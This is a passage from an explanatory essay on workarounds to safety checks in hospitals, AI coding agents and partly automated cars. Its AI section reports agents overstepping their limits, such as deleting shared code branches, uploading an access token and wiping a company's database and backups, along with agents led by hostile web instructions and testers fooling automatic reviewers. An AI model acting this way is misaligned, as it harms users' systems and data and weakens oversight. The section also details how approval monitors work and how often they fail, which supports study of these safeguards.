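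Hospitals can't remove the manual option, because nurses need it during resuscitations, emergency transport and computer failures, but they can make it less tempting. *Collaboration to Remove Barriers to Pump Integration With the Electronic Health Record* describes a project at seven hospitals that asked users what made it hard to use the connection between pumps and the health record, then addressed those problems. The share of infusions that used the connection rose from 79.4% to 91.8%.

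### Monitor alarms

A bedside monitor tracks signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when a reading passes a limit. Staff don't have to choose a drug from a list for the alarm to work. They lose this protection when they respond late, turn down the volume or switch the alarm off.

One study cited in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* found that intensive care patients averaged 950 to 987 alarms a day, or about 40 an hour. Of these, 70.8% were valid and 15.3% were false. A valid alarm can still need no action, as when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds. This may reconcile the study's figures with the estimates cited in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, that 72% to 99% of alarms are irrelevant or need no action. A short delay before the alarm sounds might prevent these brief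 alarms, which better sensors would not, but it would also delay the alarm in a real emergency.

Missed alarms can be fatal. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a study of a questionnaire on alarm fatigue, cites 566 alarm-related deaths in databases kept by the Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Such reports can't show how many of these patients would have survived if someone had responded sooner.

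The number of alarms may have a small effect on response times on average. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The median for low-severity alarms rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour, and the median for high-severity alarms rose by one second for every 128.

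If more alarms cause slower responses, removing ten low-severity alarms an hour would shorten the median response by only about two seconds. But a quarter of low-severity alarms went unconfirmed for more than 14 minutes, and we can't infer much about those delays from a change in the median. Confirming an alarm also doesn't prove that anyone looked at the patient.

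## Why hospitals live with workarounds

Many obstacles that lead to workarounds look easy to remove. Hospitals can replace weak batteries and label drugs that have no barcode, yet Finnish pharmacists were still complaining about both problems in 2023, fifteen years after Koppel and colleagues described them. Such faults persist partly because nurses are good at coping with them, so the people who could fix them often don't hear about them.

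### Twelve reports for 166 problems

For *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed 12 nurses. They recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's drugs for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, where something the nurse needed was missing or something got in the way. Typical problems were missing drugs, broken equipment and meals wrong for a patient's diet.

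For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to carry on. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but nobody learned that the linen supply was too small, and the other unit now had less.

Second-order problem solving also deals with the cause. The researchers counted any step that drew attention to a problem, even if nothing came of it, but found such steps for only 7% of problems, or about 12. In one case, a nurse from intensive care had moved a sleeping child to another ward without taking him off his specialized bed. The ward nurse returned the bed, then phoned the intensive care manager to prevent the same mistake from happening again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

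Poor nursing is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for good nursing. The sample was small, though, and a third of the observation time came from one community hospital. The observers may also have missed problems that nurses raised later, such as at a staff meeting. But even if nurses reported twice as many problems as the observers saw them report, they would still have left most unreported.

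Tucker and Edmondson argue that nurses make first-order fixes partly because they learn to take personal responsibility for their patients and to solve problems independently, which are qualities hospitals value. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. The nurse who fetched the linen saw this as part of her job and brought back extra sets for her colleagues.

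Nurses also had less time to report failures because they lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to coping with them. About 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence. When nurses did need help, they tended to ask someone they knew well instead of the person best able to fix the problem.

### A scanner that fails on every shift

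Suppose a ward's scanner battery dies once per shift. Each time, a nurse spends five minutes borrowing a scanner from the next ward. With three shifts a day, this happens 1,095 times a year and takes about 91 hours of nurses' time. Reporting the fault and following it up would take one nurse 20 minutes.

A report would clearly help the ward, but it is less certain to help the nurse who makes it. If 30 nurses share the shifts equally, each loses about three hours a year to the battery. A nurse who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will respond can expect to save about 18 minutes by reporting it, which is less than the 20 minutes the report takes. The nurse would also have to make the report during today's round, while patients are waiting, and any of the other 29 nurses could do it instead.

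If the hospital acted on half the reports, the expected time saved would rise to about an hour and a half. A hospital's record of responding may therefore matter more than reminders to report. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes but had stopped because no one seemed to listen.

Borrowing a scanner keeps the safety check, although it may leave the other ward's nurses without a scanner. Some other quick fixes make the check useless. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Workarounds* (2020) describes a nurse who couldn't scan a crinkled barcode. She was supposed to type in the number printed on the packet, but it was too small for her to read, so she prepared to copy the number from the computer screen. The software would then have compared the order with itself and approved whatever drug she was holding.

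### Why managers see little wrong

When nurses cope well, their managers see patients getting their drugs and a ward that seems to work. Nurses also bear much of the cost. Nine of the ten nurses Tucker and Edmondson watched for an entire shift stayed an average of 45 minutes late, without extra pay, to finish their work. The researchers estimated that coping with failures wasted $256,000 of nursing time a year at a 200-bed hospital, an expense that hospital budgets don't list separately.

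They call this balance illusory because constant coping eventually exhausts nurses, leaving them even less energy to look for the causes of problems and leading some to leave. This is plausible, and some nurses they interviewed described burnout, but the researchers did not follow anyone long enough to show that coping caused it.

Harm is also too rare for most managers to learn from it directly. Suppose a ward's staff take a shortcut 50 times a day, and it seriously injures a patient once in every 100,000 uses. The ward would have one such injury about every five and a half years, and a manager who stayed for three years would have a 58% chance of never seeing one. Across 100 similar wards, however, there would be about 18 injuries a year.

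Even managers who know about a risky practice may leave it alone. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, argues that they weigh the certain unpleasantness of confronting someone against an accident that seems unlikely. A hospital with only one neurosurgeon, for example, may tolerate that person's behavior for fear that they will resign. Supervisors may also tone down what they tell their superiors, because rule breaking makes their own unit look bad.

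### The 95% scanning standard

Managers who rarely see harm need some other sign that patients are safe, and many American hospitals use their scanning rate. The Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) sets out four requirements for barcode medication administration:

- The hospital uses scanning in all of its general wards, intensive care units, labor and delivery units, and certain other units.
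- Nurses scan both the patient and the drug for at least 95% of the doses in those units that have a barcode.
- The software warns of a wrong patient, drug, dose or time, and of the need for a second nurse's check.
- The hospital has at least six of eight measures against workarounds.

A hospital that meets three of the four criteria gets the second-highest of four ratings, according to the Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026).

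Several of the eight measures encourage second-order fixes, including keeping spare equipment, running a help desk that responds quickly to urgent problems, and telling staff when the hospital has fixed a fault that may have led to workarounds.

But the 95% rate leaves out many doses. Excluding drugs without barcodes is fair to nurses, who can't scan them, but it makes hospitals with poor labeling look better than they are. On the Norwegian wards that Mulac and colleagues studied, 22% of drugs had no barcode. A hospital like that could reach 95% by scanning only 74% of all its doses. Labeling the remaining drugs could lower its rate, because those drugs would then count and might be awkward to scan. Leapfrog also excludes emergency departments, operating rooms and radiology, so an unscanned dose like the one Vaught gave at Vanderbilt would not affect the rate.

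The rate also counts scans of spare wristbands as compliance, and a 2026 rule change gave it more weight. Hospitals that reach 95% in every applicable unit now automatically get credit for two of the eight measures, running projects to improve scanning and showing that the projects worked, so they need only four of the other six. They can meet the full standard without watching any nurse use the scanner, although direct observation is the measure most likely to reveal a wristband taped to a doorjamb. Leapfrog made the change in response to feedback from hospitals. It spares good hospitals some unnecessary work, but Leapfrog identifies them by a rate that workarounds can inflate.

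Managers may also have a personal stake in the scanning rate. Leapfrog asks hospitals whether their Leapfrog results affect senior managers' performance reviews or pay. If they do, those managers benefit from a high rate even if nurses reach it by scanning spare barcodes.

Hospitals with high rates aren't necessarily cheating. The share of graded hospitals meeting the standard has nearly doubled since 2018, and much of that rise probably reflects more real scanning, although the logs aren't enough to determine how much.

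### What Vaughan meant by normalization of deviance

People may also stop seeing a workaround as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance while studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damage to the seals after earlier flights and repeatedly tried to fix it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk.

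In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the Challenger case because she expected to find managers breaking rules. More than a year into the project, she examined the three most controversial supposed violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. Outsiders saw the decisions as deviant after the accident, but the people who made them had thought they were doing their jobs properly.

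The idea changes somewhat when writers apply it to hospitals. Engineers and managers at NASA got used to a sign of danger while following the rules, whereas a nurse who scans a spare wristband is breaking a rule and usually knows it. Banja uses the term for violations that a group repeats until they seem routine and acceptable. Newcomers see senior colleagues break the rule, the group rewards newcomers for fitting in, and everyone finds reasons why the rule is unnecessary.

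One of his examples comes from a neonatal nurse. At her hospital, a second nurse had to watch whenever someone threw away leftover medicine, then enter a password at the drug cabinet. The rule was meant to prevent theft, but the nurses disliked interrupting one another and resented the suspicion. They shared their passwords, so the records would have shown a witness every time even if one of them had been stealing drugs.

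Banja's evidence is mainly anecdotes, accident cases and a survey of more than 1,700 health professionals, who found it very hard to confront colleagues about problems such as rule breaking. This is good evidence that staff break rules and keep quiet about it, but weaker evidence for Banja's central claim that people worry less about a violation each time nothing bad follows. To test that claim, researchers would need to follow the same staff over time.

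Evidence from other hospitals partly fits the idea. Vaught described overrides as an everyday practice at Vanderbilt, and the 2013 review of nurses' workarounds found whole groups that treated them as normal. But in research cited by Grailey and colleagues, nurses typically developed workarounds within a day, too soon for a long run of good luck to have reassured them. Time pressure and faulty equipment probably better explain why nurses first take a shortcut, though normalization may help explain why they keep taking it.

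### Australian nurses: expert or "naughty"

In *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) found that many nurses still thought their workarounds were wrong, so normalization was incomplete. They studied six wards at two Australian teaching hospitals, where nurses used electronic medication records on laptops mounted on carts. After mapping the official steps for giving a drug, a researcher observed all or part of 91 shifts, including nights and weekends, and followed individual nurses during 61 of them. The study also included 46 interviews and seven focus groups. Of the 113 participants, 106 were nurses.

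When talking about workarounds, many nurses lowered their voices and used words such as "naughty" and "dodgy". In a private interview, one nurse denied using workarounds, although the researcher had seen her do so. In a group discussion with senior staff, she agreed that they were a normal part of the job.

Nurses also described workarounds as signs of skill, resourcefulness and trust. For some drugs, a second nurse had to come to the bedside as a witness. One nurse took it as a sign of respect for her work when a colleague signed without coming. Another said that patients would die waiting for their medicines if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug. She said a second nurse always went for the most complex or dangerous drugs, so she was using her own judgment of the risk to decide when the check was needed.

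Nurses believed that managers tacitly relied on some of these practices. Hospital policy allowed only permanent staff to hold the keys to the drug cupboard, for example, but managers sometimes put temporary nurses in charge of a ward. One temporary nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong. If the nurses were right, the hospital got the work done while the nurse took the blame for any accident. The study reports little of the managers' view.

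The two hospitals also show how a visible measure can change what staff record. At one, a warning appeared beside the patient's name on the ward list whenever a dose was overdue. Colleagues could easily find out which nurse was responsible, and nurses took the warning as a sign of personal failure. At the other, the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and nurses mostly saw it as a useful reminder. Nurses at the second hospital also shared responsibility for patients as a team, which may explain part of the difference.

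Some nurses marked late drugs as "delayed" to clear the warning. Others gave drugs early and recorded them at the scheduled time. The staff who ran the software acknowledged that the recorded times did not always match when nurses gave the drugs.

Debono and colleagues did not measure medication errors or injuries, so their study can't show whether the nurses' judgments were sound. It covered only two hospitals, and one person did all the observing. The ethics approval numbers suggest that the fieldwork began more than a decade before publication, so the software may have changed since. The long observation is still a strength, because interviews alone would not have revealed that a nurse's denial contradicted what the researcher had seen.

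### When does an adaptation help the patient?

Some safety researchers think hospitals are wrong to treat every workaround as a threat. They distinguish Safety-I, which tries to prevent harm by making people follow procedures, from Safety-II, which studies how people keep work going safely when conditions change. They argue that nobody can write a procedure for every situation, and that patients depend on staff who can adapt.

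The nurses in Australia faced situations that support this argument. Sometimes a patient needed a drug, but the order had expired and no doctor was available to renew it. Giving the drug broke the rules, but waiting could harm the patient. Hospital rules can also conflict with each other, as when a nurse must take the cart to the bedside but also avoid spreading resistant bacteria from an isolation room.

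However, an adaptation that solves one problem can create another, sometimes for someone else. The first three examples in this table come from Debono and colleagues, and the last two from Banja.

| Adaptation | Benefit | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the cart outside an isolation room | Less risk of infection for other patients | The patient inside may get the wrong drug |
| Giving a drug early and recording it later | The nurse keeps up with the round | A colleague may give the dose again |
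| Borrowing another patient's medicine | One patient gets the drug sooner | The other patient's dose may be missing |
| Tearing a fingertip off a glove to feel a baby's vein | Fewer needle sticks | The baby may get an infection |
| Sharing passwords for witnessing drug disposal | Fewer interruptions | Someone may steal drugs unnoticed |

In most of these cases, the person who uses the workaround sees the benefit at once but may never see the harm. The technician who tore her glove knew immediately whether she had found the vein. If the baby developed an infection days later, she would probably not connect it to the glove. A nurse who borrows a medicine may go home before anyone notices it is missing. So even experienced nurses' sincere belief that a workaround helps patients is weak evidence that it does.

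Managers are not necessarily better judges. They may know more about infections and thefts across the hospital, but if the record shows that a drug was given on time, they can't tell that the nurse gave it an hour early, or why. A good decision needs both the nurse's knowledge of the patient and someone else's knowledge of what happens later or on other wards.

Research by Tucker and others, published in 2020 and cited by Debono and colleagues, suggests that workarounds have better results when staff use them to get past a failure, such as missing equipment, than when they use them to avoid a procedure. This seems plausible, but the two uses are hard to tell apart in practice, as with the "scanner not available" entries on the busiest London ward.

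Lichtner and Dowding ask whether the adaptation keeps the check, which is often a more useful question. In some isolation rooms, a colleague stood at the door and read the record aloud while the nurse prepared and gave the drug. This kept the cart out of the room and still let the nurse compare the drug with the order. But it required a second nurse, so a short-staffed ward could not do it for every dose.

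Debono and colleagues propose that hospitals sort their policies into three categories in advance. Staff could work around a "green" policy when this helped the patient and an "orange" one only with advice from a senior colleague, but they could never work around a "red" one. The researchers did not test this proposal. It would at least make the hospital share responsibility for a decision that nurses now make alone, though the orange category would work only if a senior colleague were available when needed.

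They also suggest dropping checks that do little good. According to research they cite, a second nurse's check adds little safety unless that nurse checks independently. A hospital without enough staff for independent checks may be better off requiring a second check only for its most dangerous drugs. Some of the Australian nurses were already limiting second checks this way unofficially.

Any of these changes requires managers to know which workarounds their staff use. Banja recommends that hospitals protect staff who speak up, and Tucker and Edmondson found that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit. On safety visits to wards, Patient Safety Solutions first tells staff that nobody will be punished for their answers, then asks whether they ever use workarounds. It warns that managers who ask must also be ready to fix the problems they hear about.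 The senior nurses on London's ward N1 did both as part of their scanning campaign.

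## AI tools at work: approval prompts waved through and company rules bypassed

Software developers who use AI coding agents face a choice much like a doctor's with a prescribing alert. These agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Given a goal such as fixing a login page, an agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands on the developer's computer and uses the results to choose its next step. Before some of these actions, it shows the user an approval prompt, a request for permission. The user can answer each prompt, turn off prompts for certain actions, or turn them all off.

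Developers who approve an AI tool's requests without checking them are mostly trying to get their work done, as are staff who use AI tools their employer has not approved. Their motives differ from those of people who set out to misuse a model.

### Why a coding agent asks first

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that some of an AI agent's actions don't show up in the finished code that a developer reviews. For example, the agent can delete data by running a command or expose a password by opening a file.

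Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own log. In one, its agent, Claude Code, misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning the agent pursued the user's goal but went further than the user wanted. An agent can also mistake a shared system for a test copy, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page.

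Approval prompts often give the user little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show only the raw command on a single line. Even a developer who reads every word may not know what will happen, because a short command can start a long script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often running without prompts leads to mishandled files.

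### How often users approve

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The agent and the people using it had changed, so the increase does not necessarily mean that users had become less careful.

Many users no longer saw the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the program not to ask again about commands. Almost half of the users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands through, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. OpenAI found similarly broad rules among a "sizable minority" of its own staff (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

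Users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

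Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise and now step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but their reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Watching also works only if the user has time to react. In April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

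Surveys give some idea of what people do when a prompt appears. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

| Response to permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
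| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

The true share who have become less careful is probably higher, since people tend to describe their own habits favorably. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

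Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action by an AI agent without close review. Twenty-one percent often let the agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

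Developers who knew about the danger were no more cautious either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Like the London nurses who believed in scanning but were relieved when the scanner broke, these developers were already aware of the risks, so a training course on them would probably change little.

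### What a 97% approval rate means

Users may approve 97% of prompts because nearly all the requests are harmless, or because users have stopped reading the prompts, as doctors with alert fatigue do. The approval rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous and another 30 are safe but unhelpful, such as a clumsy way of solving the problem. One developer rejects all five dangerous requests and 25 of the unhelpful ones. Another rejects all 30 unhelpful requests but approves the five dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. The second pattern is plausible, because developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were more likely to step in when an agent misunderstood the task (65%) than when it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

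As with drug alerts, the more useful figure is the share of dangerous requests that people approve. To measure it, researchers could have experts judge a sample of approved requests, or plant dangerous requests among ordinary ones. They could also measure how long users look at each prompt, and whether users become less likely to reject equally dangerous requests as a session goes on.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it planted a clearly dangerous command in one approval prompt, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

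This is the best evidence that people stop reading the prompts, but it probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, since the stakes were equally low throughout. However, the testers who clicked fastest may also have been the ones who reached the fiftieth prompt, which could explain some of the decline.

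Other data suggest that most requests are harmless. When OpenAI had a separate AI agent review a sample of requests that its staff had approved, the reviewer also approved 99.1% of them. Users can also be selective when a question seems worth their attention. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work, though many probably wanted a different approach and had not spotted a danger. Both explanations of the 97% are therefore partly right. Nearly all requests are safe, which teaches users to approve without reading, so they also approve the rare dangerous one.

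### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who ran the online course platform DataTalks.Club, described a loss of this kind in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service. To save money and trouble, he decided to have the two sites share one setup. Claude Code had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware.

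Grigorev managed the setup with Terraform, a program that can build or destroy an entire system of servers and databases. Terraform first lists the changes it is about to make, so that someone can check them, and then carries them out. In a passage quoted in a forum thread about the loss, Grigorev wrote that he let the agent run both steps and did not review the list himself.

Fortune (2026) reports that he had recently changed laptops, and a small setup mistake caused the software to misidentify which parts of the system were real. It was supposed to delete duplicates but erased the live system, including a database with two and a half years of course records. It also deleted the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data within about a day.

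The agent's mistake was one of several causes. A person working alone could have made the same error on the new laptop, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it far less serious. Terraform's list of changes was meant to catch this kind of error, but Grigorev had left the checking to the same agent that was making the changes. PocketOS had similar weaknesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the agent could use access tokens with broad permissions.

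### Restricted working environments

Vendors have responded mainly by showing users fewer approval prompts. One method is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and which websites it can reach. The user sees a prompt only when an action would exceed those limits.

Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and reported that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). The products and settings differ, so these figures don't show which sandbox is better.

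A sandbox enforces limits without relying on anyone's attention, but it needs upkeep. Anthropic acknowledges that each new task may need its own configuration and that anything requiring wider network access breaks the isolation. A developer whose agent keeps hitting the boundary has a reason to switch the sandbox off. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some users of OpenAI's coding agent get so frustrated with its restrictions that they switch to a mode with no enforced limits.

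### Automatic review

OpenAI and Anthropic have added a second model that reviews risky actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. The second model checks most other actions against the user's instructions and a list of dangerous action types. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

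OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by its agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and blocked seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

The table shows the error rates the two companies have published. OpenAI's figure for wrongly blocked requests is an upper limit, because users had approved those requests and some of their approvals may have been mistakes.

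| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, invented overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI, requests that users had approved | – | At most 0.9% |
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |

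Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from actions its agent actually attempted. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

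The company accepted more misses in exchange for blocking fewer harmless actions. Its review has a quick stage and a slower one that rechecks whatever the quick stage flagged. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Hospitals make the same trade-off when they turn off drug alerts that are usually irrelevant.

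Whether automatic review makes users safer depends on how carefully they reviewed commands before. In the test with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the reviewer let through. If users miss 86% of dangerous commands and the reviewer misses 11%, an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions before users were worse off. But Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review major changes to live systems themselves.

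Anthropic also compared real-use sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users choose the mode themselves, possibly according to the task, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

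Both companies are also judging their own products, and they benefit when agents run for longer. Still, they have published failures as well as successes. OpenAI reports that testers misled its automatic reviewer into approving actions, and it warns that automatic review does not guarantee security.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A new user who keeps the default therefore does not approve each action.

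### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers little support for the idea that people who ignore prompts because there are too many would look harder at a smaller number. In it, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

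Some participants approved or refused every action. Others saw only the actions that an automatic check had not cleared. The rest set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
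| Automatic check, then participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The automatic check sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, but they blocked slightly fewer of them than the people who had to answer almost twice as many prompts. An automatic reviewer that passes doubtful cases to a person therefore still depends on that person's judgment. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about developers who see hundreds.

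Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. Some caution is warranted because Yan recruited extra participants for this group after the initial random assignment.

Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most travelers would not mind. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action approved 32% of the unrequested ones.

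Even so, these participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, 13.6% of whom refused a dangerous command. One likely reason is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a before-and-after comparison of the code were less likely to wave through four types of action, including destructive commands. Neither finding proves that clearer prompts would make people more careful, but vendors could easily rewrite their prompts and test the effect.

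### AI tools the employer has not approved

Approval prompts can't protect people who use tools without them. Many employees use AI tools their employer has never approved, often free public chatbots, and may paste confidential information into them.

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Fifty-seven percent said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

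These shares count only employees who admitted the behavior, so the true figures may be higher. But only about two in five employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of the rule breakers may have broken a general rule on confidential data or just assumed that their employer would object. Employees may also hide their use of AI because they want the credit, without breaking any rule.

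In January 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells information and AI products to hospitals, published a survey of more than 500 clinicians and administrators at American health organizations. About 40% had come across unapproved AI tools at work, nearly 20% had used one, and about 10% had used one in direct patient care. The most common reason for using one was faster work. Others said that the tool was better than the approved ones or that their employer had approved nothing suitable. Nurses give much the same reasons for working around barcode scanners.

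If those are the reasons, a ban alone is unlikely to work, because the task is still slow without the tool. Offering an approved tool that works as well seems more promising. Some employers have tried something similar with coding agents. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Claude Code's auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to turn the checks off altogether. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees so that nobody had to maintain a personal list of permitted commands.

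Anthropic tells both stories to promote the product. It reports that the automatic reviewer blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which suggests that engineers were using it. It does not report how many still turned the checks off. There is even less evidence on unapproved chatbots. To learn whether an approved alternative works, an employer would have to measure how many staff used outside tools before and after introducing it. Staff who hide their AI use are unlikely to answer truthfully unless they trust that nobody will punish them.

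## Partly automated cars: drivers who evade attention checks

A partly automated car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver remains responsible for it. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Unlike a coding agent that stops and waits for its user's approval, the car keeps moving, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when the software gets something wrong.

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. The company's Full Self-Driving system also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Tesla requires "fully attentive" drivers for both, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

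Nurses have to use whatever scanner the hospital bought, usually with other patients waiting, whereas drivers choose a partly automated system, mostly for convenience, and may look away just to check a phone. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) shows how heavily some people rely on such a system. No employer supervises these drivers, so the car has to check on them with a sensor in the steering wheel, a camera in the cabin, or both.

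### From a gray icon to a lockout

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied how drivers respond to these checks. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the sequence of warnings on a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied entirely on a sensor measuring turning force on the steering wheel.

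If the sensor did not detect the driver's hands for a short time, the screen showed a gray icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could clear this reminder in a second or two by doing so or by touching certain controls. If the driver did not respond, the car added louder and more visible alarms. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and the driver could not override the lockout.

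### A month with Autopilot

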